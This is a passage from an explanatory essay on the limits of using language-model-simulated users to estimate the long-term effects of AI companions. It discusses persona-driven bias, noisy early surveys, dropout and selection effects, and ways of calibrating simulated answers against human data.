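Suppose lonely users rate a companion 0 and other users rate it +2, whether it is warm or neutral. If the model simulates a lonely user 60% of the time when the companion is warm and 40% of the time when it is neutral, the average rating is 0.8 for the warm version and 1.2 for the neutral one. The warm version appears to do harm, although neither group's rating depends on the version.

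The Google DeepMind researchers looked for such shifts by asking simulated users about things the treatment should not change, such as their race or citizenship. Most personas specified only age and sex. In one test, the treatment was a leading statement before a political question. In two others, it was an AI agent that praised or criticized a book or film. In most models, these answers differed noticeably between treatments, though the size of the difference varied widely.

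Some of that difference is due to chance. The researchers typically ran 30 trials per persona and treatment. When two options are equally likely, the share of answers choosing one of them differs by about ten percentage points on average between two sets of 30. Some of the check questions were also about political opinions, which a leading statement could actually change. Questions about race and citizenship are cleaner tests, but they may not reveal shifts in a trait such as loneliness.

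Adding facts to the persona often reduced the problem if the facts were relevant. In the political test, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased the differences for several models. Adding answers to questions about religion and the specific topic then reduced them. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the added facts made little difference in the conversations about books and films. The researchers stress that their method can't guarantee that the bias is gone.

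The passage of time could have the same effect, although the study did not test this. Describing someone in a prompt as having talked to a companion every day for five years also suggests what sort of person they are. The model may simulate a lonelier person in year five than in year one, and a researcher would then mistake the difference between two simulated people for the effect of four years of use.

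### Calibrating without answers from the future

Prediction-powered inference and similar corrections need human answers, but nobody has yet used the current kind of chatbot for five years. Researchers have several partial substitutes for those answers.

The most obvious correction is to survey real users in the first year or two. In the invented example, the human standard deviation after one year is 1.29 times the simulated one. If a researcher widened the simulated spread by that factor in every year, the simulated share with regrets in year five would rise from 1.7% to 5.1%, still well short of the 13% among people. The correction fails because differences in the rate of change have hardly begun to show after one year, when they account for only 0.09 of the 1.09 units of variance among people.

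The researcher could try to measure those rates directly, but the answers are noisy. If test-retest reliability at the start is 0.8, each answer has an error variance of 0.25. The observed changes over one year then have a variance of 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.59, of which only 15% is real change. Someone who treated all of it as real and projected it forward would forecast regret among 31% of users. After three years, 62% of the variance in observed changes is real, so waiting helps considerably. Statistical models can also separate noise from change if people answer in several waves, but a forecast would still have to assume that the early rates continue.

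Dropout, which nearly halved Lin's consumer panel in eight weeks, makes early waves less reliable still.

Surveys of long-standing users cover more time but have a more serious selection problem. Suppose that by year five, 80% of the people with regrets have quit, along with 20% of the others. Only about 4% of the remaining users would then express regret, compared with 13% of everyone who started. That 4% is close enough to the simulation's 1.7% to look like confirmation, even though the survey misses unhappy people who quit and the simulation never produced them in the first place. A researcher could avoid this by tracing everyone who started, but they would still be early adopters who began with older and less capable companions.

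Chat logs can make the simulated history more realistic. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) built personas from real users' long-term logs to test how an AI assistant with memory responds when a mental health crisis follows months of ordinary conversation. Such logs come only from people who kept chatting, and may not include users' overall judgment of the experience. *SimAI* (2026) simulates psychologically vulnerable users to look for dangerous replies, such as those that reinforce delusions. The paper warns that its safety estimates depend on how well the simulator covers real patients' behavior, and that the simulator may miss differences between patients and changes over time. Both approaches are better suited to finding failures than to estimating how many users they would harm.

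Another substitute is to compare simulated effects with results from similar experiments or small pilot studies, as Li and Ji recommend. If neither exists, researchers can change the content of the treatment and check whether the simulated answers change sensibly. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in two of the climate messages, GPT-4o-mini's estimated effects on belief and policy support became smaller, as they should. Its estimates for action showed no consistent pattern. This check can expose a bad simulation, but passing it does not show that the estimated effects are accurate.

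Older panels contain real answers given many years apart. The Dutch panel that Jia and colleagues used includes 6,276 people who gave both earlier answers and the 2023 answers to be predicted. Researchers could use such data to measure how quickly the spread of simulated answers falls behind the spread of human answers on subjects such as health or work. Applying the result to AI companions would mean assuming that models make similar errors about an experience with no comparable written record.

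Even good data from the right people may not reveal who will be unhappy. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) found that outcomes in many areas of life were hard to predict from years of detailed records, and machine learning did little better than a simple procedure. Better calibration might therefore bring the forecast share of users with regrets close to 13% without letting forecasters identify most of those users in advance.
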